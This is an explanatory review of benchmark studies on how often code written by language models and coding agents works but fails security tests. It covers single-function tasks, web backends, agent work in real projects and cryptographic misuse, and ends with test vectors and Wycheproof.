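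Santos de Moura and colleagues argue for reporting func-sec@k at both k = 1 and k = 50. The score at k = 50 estimates whether the model can produce a working and secure program at all. Suppose one model writes secure, working code half the time on every task, while another always does so on half the tasks and never on the rest. Both have a func-sec@1 of 0.50, but at k = 50 the first scores almost 1 and the second still scores 0.50. The first model needs more consistency or someone to select its good programs, but selection won't help the second on the tasks where it always fails.

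Chen and colleagues raised a similar question about Codex, asking whether a model can't write secure code or can but doesn't. The choice of k can also change a study's conclusion. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the gap narrowed significantly from the first to the newest of the large Google models they tested at k = 50, but not at k = 1.

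## How often does working code from current models fail security tests?

When the newest flagship models write single functions that involve security, 13% to 28% of their programs work but fail a security test. Coding agents, which let a model read a project, edit its files and run the result, do much worse on tasks built around past vulnerabilities in real software, where most of their working code is insecure.

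### Seven model families on the same tasks

The figures for single functions come from Santos de Moura and colleagues, who gave 32 models from seven families the 119 tasks in CWEval. Google and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, while Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax publish theirs, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The team tested three successive versions of each family's flagship model, along with any cheaper, compact versions. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800.

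Among the newest flagship models, the functionality-security gap at one attempt ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's gap had already fallen from 0.30 for GPT-4o to about 0.10 for GPT-5, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not narrow it further.

The gap for Google's models fell only slightly, from about 0.31 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of working programs that failed a security test fell more, from roughly 44% to 30%, because the newer model wrote working code 94% of the time, up from 69%. A developer who throws away broken programs is therefore better off with the newer model.

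Every family narrowed its gap significantly between its first and newest versions, either at one attempt or at 50, but none closed it. At 50 attempts, the middle versions of the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot flagships had wider gaps than the first versions, meaning there were more tasks on which they wrote working code but no secure version in 50 tries.

Some of the improvement may not reflect better security knowledge. CWEval came out before most of these models, so its tasks may have been in their training data. Later versions also differ from earlier ones in size and in whether they reason before answering. Neither point helps explain why the newest models still fail.

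A compact model is sometimes a worse choice for security than its flagship. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared compact models with their flagships in 22 cases, and in nine they found a significant difference in the gap between how often each model wrote working code and how often it wrote secure code. The compact model had the wider gap in eight of those nine. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, wrote working code almost as often as the larger V4 Pro but wrote secure code less often, so a buyer who ran only functional tests would not see that it was less secure. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is six months newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a narrower gap at one attempt.

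### Flaws that persist and flaws that return

Two weaknesses hardly improved. Nearly all the working programs from almost every model were vulnerable to log injection, where an attacker uses a line break in a message to forge a log entry, and to HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), a similar mistake in response headers. A web server starts each response with a list of headers, one per line. If a program copies a user's text into a header without removing line breaks, an attacker can add headers or even replace the page that follows. The models' programs often checked carefully that the header was of the right type, then copied the text in unchanged.

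The models seem able to avoid response splitting, because the fix is a single step. GPT-5 avoided it in more than half of its working programs, an improvement over earlier models that GPT-5.6 Sol partly lost.

Other weaknesses varied by model family. In cross-site scripting (CWE-79), a program puts a user's text into a web page without making it harmless, so the text can run as code in other visitors' browsers. On the CWEval tasks, code from OpenAI's flagship model no longer had this flaw, but every working program from the Qwen models still did.

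Newer models also made mistakes that older ones had avoided:

- GPT-4o never read past the end of an array on the tasks that test for this (CWE-125), but OpenAI's newest models sometimes did.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never let a calculation exceed the largest number a variable can hold (CWE-190). Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than any other model of its generation.
- GPT-5.6 Luna, a compact model, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that caused the most trouble overall.

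In at least one case, the text-search task described earlier, the cause seems to be that newer models write more elaborate code, using regular expressions instead of a plain search.

These regressions show that upgrading a model can reduce security on a particular task. They are weak evidence about whole types of weakness, because CWEval has so few tasks for some of them. Santos de Moura and colleagues recommend rerunning security checks after every change of model, which seems sensible even if the regressions are limited to particular tasks.

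### The same flaw in different languages

How often working code is insecure can depend heavily on the programming language. Among working programs from all 32 models that checked the signature on a login token, 73% of those in Go and 71% of those in C did so insecurely, compared with 4% of those in Python. Python's library forces the safe choice, so the models could do well in Python without knowing more about security.

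Python did far worse than JavaScript on another task, reading data in the YAML format. Some YAML loaders run code hidden in the data. 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript ones. The Python prompt had already imported an unsafe loader, and most programs used it. About one in five called the safe function instead, and all of those were secure. The JavaScript loader is safe by default.

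C was the least secure language for 27 of the 32 models, even excluding the tasks specifically about memory errors. One reason is that safe code takes more work in C. A Python or Go program can prevent cross-site scripting with one call to a standard function, but in C the model has to write that function itself, and it usually doesn't.

Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models take the shortest path available in the language or the prompt, secure or not. Comparing languages wouldn't prove this on its own, because languages differ in many ways, but the team also read samples of the code and repeatedly found the same shortcuts. If they are right, library maintainers could prevent some flaws in generated code by making the safe option the default.

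### Are newer models "smarter, but not safer"?

An earlier study, *Smarter, but Not Safer*, used the same tasks and reached a gloomier conclusion. Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Each model wrote ten programs per task. At ten attempts, the gap for the last version tested was 10% for GPT, 17.7% for Claude and 25.2% for Llama. The gap had narrowed significantly for GPT and Claude but not for Llama. They concluded that the private models had made "marginal improvements" and that open-weight models had stagnated.

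The improvement for GPT and Claude looks more than marginal in their own results. They describe the gap as narrowing by about 0.05, but for GPT that covers only the change from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. The gap narrowed by 0.216 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, and by 0.129 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Functional scores on this benchmark were already close to their ceiling, so most of the change came from more secure code.

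The two studies found similar drops in the gap for OpenAI's models. At one attempt, it fell from 0.360 to 0.144 in the earlier study and from 0.30 to 0.13 in the later one. Cannavale and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning, so the improvement can't be due only to newer models reasoning before they answer. In both studies, log injection and response splitting persisted, and newer private models were worse than older ones at avoiding out-of-bounds reads.

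The two studies' results differ for open-weight models, mainly because they tested different ones. The earlier study included only one open-weight family, Llama, and the last version it tested was a model the researchers could run on their own hardware, not the largest of its generation. In the later study, the gap narrowed for all five open-weight families. DeepSeek's gap narrowed about as consistently as OpenAI's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap of 0.28 was close to Llama 4 Scout's 0.296. Signature checking was the only weakness on which the private models improved and the open-weight ones did not.

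Whether newer models are safer depends on the measure. In all seven families, the newer flagships wrote working, secure code more often than the first versions did, so they are safer in absolute terms. Narrowing the gap between how often code works and how often it is also secure is harder, because security has to improve faster than functionality. Google's newer models wrote working, secure code much more often, but the gap did not narrow when they were given one attempt.

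### Whole web backends

CWEval tests models on one function at a time, which might make security look easier or harder than it is in a full program. BaxBench instead tests them on whole web backends. In its original 2025 results, attacks succeeded against about half of the working backends.

von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, report newer scores and also extend the benchmark. They had GPT-5 invent 40 new scenarios and write both the functional tests and the attacks, with repeated checks against sample programs. The best model they tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025:

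| Scenarios | Number | Programs that worked | Worked and resisted all attacks | Share of working programs that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original BaxBench | 28 | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| New, easy | 10 | 81% | 36% | 56% |
| New, medium | 20 | 84% | 40% | 52% |
| New, hard | 10 | 83% | 25% | 70% |

The functional scores are almost the same in every row, so someone who saw only those would think the four sets were equally difficult. Even the easy scenarios, where the backend accepts only one kind of request, had more than twice the failure rate of the original scenarios.

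Part of the reason is that the new attacks are more thorough. Von Arx and colleagues also had GPT-5 write new attacks for the original 28 scenarios and ran both sets on the same programs. The new attacks marked more than twice as many programs as insecure. In several scenarios, for example, the original attacks tried to reach files outside the permitted folder, and the new ones also tried to run commands on the server. The researchers reviewed all 71 new attacks by hand and found only one unsound, so false alarms don't explain the difference.

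Many backends that had passed the experts' security tests were therefore vulnerable to attacks the experts hadn't included. But the new attacks missed 164 programs that the original ones had caught, mostly because they didn't check whether passwords were stored as plain text.

### Agents working in real projects

SusVibes is one of the main benchmarks for code written inside a large existing project. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it from 186 features of open-source Python projects. Each feature originally contained a vulnerability that someone later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do. They then ran the project's functional tests and security tests based on the fix.

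With the agent framework SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, the highest share of any combination of model and framework. It produced secure working code for only 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions were insecure. Gemini 3 Pro produced secure working code for 12.9% of the tasks, the highest share, although it solved far fewer tasks overall.

One of the tasks came from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had to write the function that checks a user's password. Some accounts have no usable password, and for those the agent's code returned "no" immediately. That answer is correct, but it arrives faster than it would for a username that doesn't exist, because Django runs a fake password check for nonexistent usernames. An attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames are real. The secure version also runs a fake check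 for accounts with no usable password.

Those models are from 2025. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones in October 2026, using 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks, 450 in total, in which an agent had to fill in missing functions, rewrite whole files or rebuild a larger part of the project. The agents' code worked on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best joint score, 25.1%, and the other five models scored between 16.4% and 24.7%.

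In one task, an agent running Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, had to write code to import an archive of YAML files. It wrote 207 lines, ran its own 33 checks, and found and fixed a bug in how the code handled damaged archives. The code then passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it used a YAML loader that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects in the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader.

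The agents did best on memory errors, writing code that was both working and secure in 34.3% of attempts. They almost never succeeded when the potential flaw was exposing information to the wrong people (0.7%) or letting a user make the server send requests to addresses it shouldn't contact (2.4%). Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a careful programmer checks array bounds without being told to, while rules about who may see what depend on how people will use the software, and the task description doesn't include those rules.

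Some of the researchers work at Alibaba, and an Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Max, helped write the tests it was scored on. It scored in the middle of the group, so this doesn't seem to have helped it much. A more important limitation is that the team favoured vulnerabilities with long, complicated fixes in large projects, which probably makes the scores lower than they would be on typical vulnerabilities.

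Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, has rerun SusVibes with newer models. The company has a commercial interest in showing that agents write insecure code, but its result for Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent (55.3% working and 7.8% also secure) was not far from the original. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which lists results up to the end of May 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 84.9% on functional tests in Cursor, an AI code editor. GPT-5.5 wrote working and secure code for 24.0% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 for 11.2%, a difference that a buyer could not have predicted from the functional scores.

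The scores have risen since then. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that in September Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.2% for working code and 37.4% for code that was also secure, so about 57% of its working solutions were insecure. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came just behind it.

These results aren't directly comparable with the original paper's, because Endor Labs leaves out tasks with overly strict tests and gives no credit for solutions that a model evidently remembered. The fixes in SusVibes have been public for years, so a model may pass because it has seen the answer. Claude Opus 5 scores higher than Fable 5.1 on security if remembered solutions count (46.4% to 41.3%), but lower if they don't (32.4% to 37.4%).

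### Why one model can have such different scores

On CWEval, 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs worked but were insecure, compared with about 64% in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Most of the difference probably comes from the tasks, since the model was the same, though it ran as an agent only in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

All of these benchmarks use tasks chosen because a specific security mistake is likely, so their failure rates don't apply to generated code in general. SusVibes also can't show that agents are worse at security than people, because the researchers chose only tasks on which the original programmer had made a security mistake.

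However, most of the security tests check only for the flaw that the task was built around, so the true failure rates on these tasks are probably higher.

The code already in a project also affects whether new code is secure. Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that Copilot wrote insecure database code when the file already contained some. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, do the same. The researchers removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once occurred and asked the agents to fill it in. Each project had similar code elsewhere, which the researchers made secure in one copy of the project and insecure in another.

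All five agents did worse in the insecure copy, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%. In one case, the agent read a similar function elsewhere in the project and included a bounds check only if that function had one.

The team chose places with similar code nearby, so the average effect in ordinary work is probably smaller. The functional check was also weak, since the code only had to build. In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web backend in a folder next to other, unrelated ones, and the difference between secure and insecure neighbours averaged only 7.8 points. Even so, a failure rate measured in well-maintained code may be much too low for a project that already has many flaws.

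### What happens when the user asks for secure code

Santos de Moura and colleagues didn't ask for secure code when they used CWEval, and neither did Wu and colleagues in their main tests. This is realistic, since few of the users in earlier studies asked for it. But the results don't show whether the models can't write secure code or just don't unless asked.

Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one extra sentence asking for an implementation that was also secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional score fell by 1.5 points. Two other models gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 1. The first three models could therefore avoid many of the flaws they had introduced without the reminder. Even with it, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were insecure, and all the models remained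 poor at deciding which information to withhold.

The results from SusVibes are less encouraging. Its prompts already included a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues also told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, its joint score rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and its functional score fell slightly. When they instead had the model identify the likely weaknesses itself before writing code, its joint score reached 14.5%, but its functional score dropped by 7 points. The extra guidance may have helped so little because Claude 4 Sonnet is an older model.

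Asking an agent to check its own work may catch some of what it missed. Sun and colleagues showed agents the insecure code they had just written and asked them to look for bugs, and on average they found the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, the agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. The researchers ran the bug review on code they already knew was insecure, so the 69.9% doesn't show how many false alarms a developer would have to sort through.

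## How often does generated cryptographic code break accepted security concepts?

Security mistakes in cryptographic code are hard to catch with functional tests because they usually leave the output correct. If a web backend lets strangers read its files, a tester can see the flaw by sending the right request. But a program that encrypts with a predictable key or a repeated nonce still returns every message intact, and the harm comes later, when an attacker studies the ciphertexts.

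Researchers therefore mostly check such code against security concepts, the accepted rules of cryptographic practice, either by reading it themselves or by having a tool or a language model read it. In 2021, Chen and colleagues checked code from Codex against two of these rules, on RSA key length and ECB mode. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024), a review of research on language models and code security, notes that several studies came across cryptographic weaknesses but did not explore them in detail. In studies that focus on cryptography, the reported rates range from 3.6% of programs with a critical flaw to 89% with at least one flaw of any kind, and much of the difference comes from what the studies count.

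### A repeated nonce in a program that works

Elsayed and colleagues found a clear example in a Rust program written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, a form of authenticated encryption in which ChaCha20 generates the keystream and Poly1305 computes the tag. Simplified, the program does this:

```
let nonce = ChaCha20Poly1305::generate_nonce(&mut OsRng);
let first = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, message);
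let second = cipher.encrypt(&nonce, message_with_label);
```

`OsRng` is the operating system's secure random number generator, so the first line creates a good nonce, and the second line uses it correctly. The third line breaks the rule, because it uses the same nonce again with the same key. (The label is extra text that the tag protects but the cipher leaves readable, such as an address.)

A functional test would decrypt both ciphertexts and get the right message each time. The usage example in the library's documentation, Docs.rs' *Crate chacha20poly1305*, makes the same check, although a comment beside the nonce says "unique per message". The *original chacha20 poly1305 construction* page for libsodium, another cryptographic library, says that the nonce should never be reused with the same key. It recommends choosing the first nonce at random and adding one for each later message, so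 nonces for this cipher have to differ but don't all have to be random.

Gemini's program happens to encrypt the same message twice, so the two ciphertexts are identical except for their tags, and an eavesdropper can tell that the message was repeated. If a developer copied the pattern into a program that sends different messages, the eavesdropper could learn the XOR of the two messages and might be able to forge new ones.

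The prompt contained a strong hint about the problem. Before the request for code, it included questions about the most critical security requirement of this kind of encryption and how to generate keys and nonces securely.

### The Rust study's 57% and 3.6%

The program was one of 240 that Elsayed and colleagues generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder. Each was supposed to encrypt and decrypt with either ChaCha20-Poly1305 or AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. The team tried four prompts for each combination of model and algorithm and collected ten programs per prompt. Only 56 programs compiled, and the team didn't check the rest for security flaws.

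They knew of no Rust tool that looked for the mistakes they expected, so they wrote an analyzer with nine rules. One rule tracks which nonce variable the program passes to each encryption call and raises an alert if the same variable appears twice with no new random value in between. Another looks for keys and nonces written directly into the code.

The analyzer flagged 32 of the 56 programs, which gives the paper's headline figure of 57%. All 32 have the same error-handling problem. They call `unwrap()` or a similar function on a cryptographic operation, which makes the program stop abruptly if the operation fails. Decryption fails when someone has tampered with a message, so an attacker could crash a server written this way by sending it a bad ciphertext. That matters for a server, but the attacker learns nothing about the key or the messages, and a short demonstration program can reasonably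 stop when it receives a forged message. An older version of the Docs.rs example handles errors the same way.

The team rated flaws in only two of the 56 programs (3.6%) as critical. One was the repeated nonce, and the other was the hardcoded key `an example very very secret key.` The older documentation uses the same key, so Gemini probably learned it from there or from code that had copied it. The documentation example also has a fixed nonce, `extra long unique nonce!`, which is not unique if more than one program uses it.

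The 3.6% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 1.0% to 12.1%, and the real uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers set the models to produce the most likely output every time, so the ten programs from one prompt may be close copies of each other.

The analyzer can also miss flaws. In the team's test on 20 cases translated from a Java benchmark, it flagged 14 of the 18 insecure cases and neither of the two secure ones. It missed keys and similar values that reached the cipher indirectly, for example through a text variable. The researchers checked its alerts by hand but do not describe manually searching for flaws it missed.

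CodeQL did worse. It raised two alerts, both false and both on the same GPT-4o program. The program created an array of zeros to hold a nonce and then filled it with secure random bytes, which is normal in Rust, but CodeQL treated the zeros as the nonce. It also missed both critical flaws. These results may not apply to other languages or weaknesses, but a clean CodeQL result seems to be very weak evidence that Rust encryption code is secure.

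Both critical flaws were in Gemini's ChaCha20-Poly1305 code. That doesn't show that Gemini is the riskiest of the three models, because it produced 15 ChaCha20-Poly1305 programs that compiled, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder produced none.

The paper's explanation of why so many programs failed to compile is also doubtful. It attributes 41.3% of the failures to calls to functions that do not exist, but the example it gives, `generate_nonce()`, does exist. The function is recommended in one of the study's prompts, and the program with the repeated nonce calls it and compiled. The example on Docs.rs also calls it, after importing `AeadCore`, which provides it. Without that import the program won't compile, so some of these failures may be due to missing imports rather than invented functions. Another function on the paper's list, `Nonce::generate()`, closely resembles one in the Docs.rs example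 for the newest version of the library, though the prompts specified an older version.

The team never ran any of the programs, so the study can't show what share of working programs were insecure.

### Java code from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

The Rust prompts named a sound algorithm and a library, but Java programmers often leave those choices to the model, and older models chose badly. *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 in September 2023, before the Copilot user study described earlier. The team wrote 48 tasks for five APIs (sets of ready-made functions that a program can call), covering cryptography, secure connections, logging in through Google, fingerprints and checks on Android devices.

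The researchers requested 30 programs per task, and 946 of the resulting programs compiled and used the intended API. They checked all of these by hand and also ran CryptoGuard, a tool that detects cryptographic misuse in Java, on the cryptography and connection code. About 70% of the programs misused the API. The rate was 62% for Java's cryptography API and 85% for secure connections.

The rate of flaws depended heavily on the task. About 3% of the programs that generated random numbers had a flaw, compared with 24% of those that encrypted with a public key. None of the programs that encrypted with a single secret key was secure. Many hard-coded a key such as `ThisIsASecretKey`, and most used ECB mode. Some programs for other tasks generated RSA keys of only 512 bits, a quarter of the recommended minimum.

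Part of the ECB problem comes from Java's cryptography API, which defaults to the insecure ECB mode when a programmer requests AES without naming a mode. Python's library for login tokens, by contrast, forces the safe choice.

Mousavi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was reproducing patterns from public code. They cite an earlier analysis of Java projects on GitHub, in which 64% of the uses of the cryptography API were insecure, close to GPT-4's 62%. Two similar percentages are weak evidence of imitation. More tellingly, GPT-4 sometimes used MD5, an outdated method of computing a short fingerprint of data, and recommended the safer SHA-256 in the explanation next to the code. At least in those cases, the insecure code wasn't due to a lack of information about the safer option.

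In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) gave the 36 tasks on cryptography and secure connections to two models newer than GPT-4: GPT-5.5, released by OpenAI in April 2026, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta. Each model wrote 30 programs per task. Among the programs that compiled and used the right API, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's and 58.5% of Llama's contained a misuse. GPT-4's rate on the same tasks was about 66%, based on combining the 2024 figures for the two APIs.

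GPT-5.5's misuse rate therefore seems to be a little over half of GPT-4's. The comparison is rough because the two teams used somewhat different instructions and settings, and one person reviewed all the programs in the newer study. Lu and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.5's reasoning, so the model might do better in normal use. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

The remaining mistakes are concentrated in a few tasks. GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes when encrypting with a public key, signing messages or generating random numbers. It often failed when it had to store keys, open a secure connection or turn a password into a key. Each of these tasks involves several decisions that the task description leaves out. To turn a password into a key securely, a program should mix in a salt, a random value that stops attackers from preparing guesses in advance, and repeat the calculation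 many times to slow down each guess. A program that uses a constant salt and only 100 repetitions is insecure, but the key it produces still works.

Small open models do worse. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, with roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters, on ten common cryptographic mistakes in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. Each model wrote 6,000 programs. Depending on the model, 46% to 64% of the programs were secure on the one point the task was designed to test. Only 21% to 56% also passed structural checks, such as compiling and calling the required functions. These figures are for the models before the paper's main intervention, which changes their internal activity to make their code safer.

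There is less evidence on whether the programming language matters. *Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code* (Kharma, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,000 programs from five 2024 models and found more cryptographic misuse and hardcoded secrets in C and C++ than in Java and Python. But Santos de Moura and colleagues summarize the same study as finding cryptographic weaknesses most often in Java and Python, so the ranking is best treated as unsettled.

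### Does it help to ask for secure code?

CIPHER, the benchmark by Manolov and colleagues, tests generated cryptographic code on 150 Python tasks, such as encrypting and storing a message, each in three wordings. The neutral wording asks for production-ready code without mentioning security. The insecure wording adds bad advice of the kind real developers give, such as turning off certificate checks for compatibility. The secure wording lists good practices to follow and known mistakes to avoid. The rest of the request stays the same, so any difference in the results should come from the advice.

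Seven models wrote five programs for each of the 450 prompts, or 15,750 in total. GPT-4o then judged each program against a list of 58 types of flaw, and had to cite the lines that showed the problem. This table gives the share of programs in which it found at least one:

| Model | Neutral wording | Secure wording | Insecure wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.2% | 88.2% | 88.9% |
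| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 76.1% | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 73.6% | 73.7% | 65.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 71.3% | 72.8% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 53.7% | 51.3% | 62.9% |
| All models | 74.2% | 71.7% | 76.9% |

Asking for secure code lowered the overall rate by only 2.5 percentage points. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash most, by about 7 points, and did nothing for GPT-5.1 Codex. (The paper also says that rates stay at 56% to 89% under secure prompting, but that is the range for all three wordings combined. For the secure wording alone it is 51.3% to 88.2%.)

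The insecure wording encourages a specific mistake, yet the overall rate of vulnerable programs was only 2.7 points higher than with the neutral wording, and for three of the models it was lower. The likely reason is that a program counts as vulnerable if it has any of the 58 flaws. For example, some encryption modes need a random starting value, called an initialization vector. If the prompt forbids a fixed one, the model may choose it at random but omit the tag that detects tampering, so the program still counts as vulnerable. Manolov and colleagues report that the secure wording often prevented the flaw it targeted, while others remained. The secure wording can therefore be more useful than the 2.5-point difference suggests, though a developer who uses it may still end up with an insecure program.

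The judge's errors also make small differences hard to interpret. The researchers checked 210 of its verdicts by hand, covering only 1.3% of the programs, and found it 85.65% accurate. It repeatedly made the mistake of flagging programs for supporting two stronger fingerprint methods in addition to the one requested. Some of its errors should cancel out because the same judge graded the code from all three prompt wordings, but a secure prompt may also change the kind of code it grades.

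The absolute rates are probably high partly because CIPHER's rules are strict. The judge must not assume that anything missing from the code is handled elsewhere. CIPHER also counts keeping a password in memory longer than necessary as a flaw, which is hard to avoid in Python because a program can't overwrite a text value once it exists. Qwen2.5 Coder, one of the smallest models, had the lowest vulnerability rate, but CIPHER has no functional tests, so it is unclear how many of the model's programs worked.

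Lu and colleagues found a much larger effect with GPT-5.5 when they told the models to act as a senior engineer, always write secure, modern code and avoid outdated algorithms. The share of GPT-5.5's valid programs with a misuse fell from 36.6% to 17.7%, while Llama's fell only from 58.5% to 53.3%. Wu and colleagues also found that one extra sentence helped GPT-5.6 Sol a lot but barely helped DeepSeek V4 Pro. Newer OpenAI models may be better at acting on a general request for security. But the Java study looked for only 13 well-known kinds of misuse, compared with CIPHER's 58, so a program had fewer ways to fail once the model had fixed the obvious problem.

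Specific information helped more than a general instruction. In another part of the Java study, a search tool added five relevant passages from manuals, code examples and lists of mistakes to each request. GPT-5.5's misuse rate fell to between 5.6% and 14.2%, depending on the search method. When the passages came only from short descriptions of the 13 known mistakes, the reviewer found no misuse in any of the 1,016 valid programs. The plain request had produced about as many valid programs.

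That zero is limited evidence of security because the reviewer checked only for the same 13 mistakes GPT-5.5 had been told about, and the code may contain others. It does show that the model could avoid all 13 when told what they were, so its misuse in the plain condition was mostly not due to a lack of ability.

The Rust study tested a similar security-focused prompt, which paired each common mistake with the function to call instead, such as one that generates a new nonce for every encryption. Of the 60 programs written from this prompt, 17 compiled, and none of those had a critical flaw. But the plain request produced only one critical flaw in 21 compiled programs, so the numbers are too small to show a benefit.

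The prompt that asked questions first did worst. Only 4 of its 60 programs compiled, and one of those repeated its nonce. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that this style of prompting, called chain-of-thought, is unsuitable for cryptographic code, but the evidence is thin. They attribute 82.1% of the failures to nonexistent functions, most often for generating nonces. If many of those programs were only missing the import described above, a prompt about nonces may have led the models to call the right function without importing it. A developer could fix that by adding one line, and a coding agent that reads the compiler's error message might fix it without help.

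### What counts as a broken rule

The same program can pass in one of these studies and fail in another. Suppose a program encrypts with AES in CBC mode, which mixes each block with the previous one, and uses a random initialization vector but no authentication tag. *Many Repairs, One Direction* treats CBC as the secure alternative to ECB, so the program would get credit on that task. It would count as vulnerable in CIPHER, which lists encryption without tamper detection as a flaw. Both verdicts are valid because the first study checks only whether the model avoided one specific error, while CIPHER checks for any error on its list.

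The prompt also limits which mistakes a model can make. Every prompt in the Rust study named an authenticated encryption algorithm, so a model that followed it could not choose ECB or leave out the authentication tag. That probably explains much of the difference between the 3.6% in Rust and the far higher rates in Java and Python. Perry and colleagues let participants choose their own encryption method, and some submitted ciphers that only swapped letters. The 3.6% is therefore closer to the risk for a developer who knows which algorithm to request, and would be a poor guide to the risk for a novice who just asks for encryption.

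Hardcoded keys and passwords are the most debatable category. Mousavi and colleagues counted all of GPT-4's key-storage programs as insecure because each had a constant password in the code. In a short example, such a password may be a placeholder, and some of the models' other explanations did include security advice that the code ignored. Replacing the placeholder with a secret stored elsewhere removes the flaw, but if a developer leaves it in, anyone who can read the code has the password. Testing whether the program stores and retrieves keys will not reveal whether the developer replaced it.

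## What can test vectors, misuse detectors and timing checks show about cryptographic code?

Reading cryptographic code line by line is slow, so programmers also use automatic checks. Test vectors show whether an algorithm gives the right output. Misuse detectors look for insecure calls to a cryptographic library, and timing checks look for code whose running time or memory accesses depend on a secret. These checks work the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the code.

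### Known-answer tests

A test vector is a set of inputs to an algorithm together with the correct output. For AES, it might be a key, a block of plaintext and the resulting ciphertext. In a known-answer test, the tester runs the code on the inputs and compares the result with the correct output. This is a functional test with an unusually good oracle, because a cryptographic standard determines every bit of the output.

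The US standards agency NIST and the Canadian government set up a validation program for cryptographic algorithms in 1995. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* page describes the current process. A testing laboratory sends a NIST server a description of what the code supports, such as the message lengths it accepts. The server generates test cases to match, the laboratory runs the code on them, and the server checks the outputs the laboratory sends back. NIST never receives the code and calls the testing "entirely black-box".

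Code could pass NIST's algorithm validation tests while leaking its key through its running time. It could also correctly implement a mode that few applications should use. The tests cover AES in several modes, including ECB, which reveals repeated blocks even when implemented correctly. NIST warns that validated algorithms alone do not satisfy FIPS 140, the government standard for complete cryptographic modules.

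### Project Wycheproof and rare inputs

Ordinary test vectors can miss bugs that appear only on unusual inputs. Google's *Project Wycheproof* (2016) announced tests for such bugs. Google's cryptographers had written the tests by going through the research literature and implementing most known attacks. The first release had more than 80 test cases and had already exposed more than 40 bugs. Some of the bugs let the team recover private keys from widely used software.

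Volunteers now maintain the collection, and C2SP's *Wycheproof* page lists vectors for dozens of algorithms, including the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Each vector is labelled "valid" if the code should accept the input, "invalid" if it should reject it, or "acceptable" if it may accept it but ideally would not. The file for AES-GCM alone has 316 vectors, according to the *Wycheproof* guide by Trail of Bits, a security company.

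An intern at Trail of Bits ran the Wycheproof test vectors on elliptic, a JavaScript library with over 10 million downloads a week, and found five vulnerabilities. The company's *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) explains the two most serious. In one, the library's code for EdDSA, a signature method, never checked that a number in each signature was smaller than a fixed limit, as the method requires. An attacker with one valid signature for a message could therefore make a different signature that elliptic would accept for the same message but stricter software would reject.

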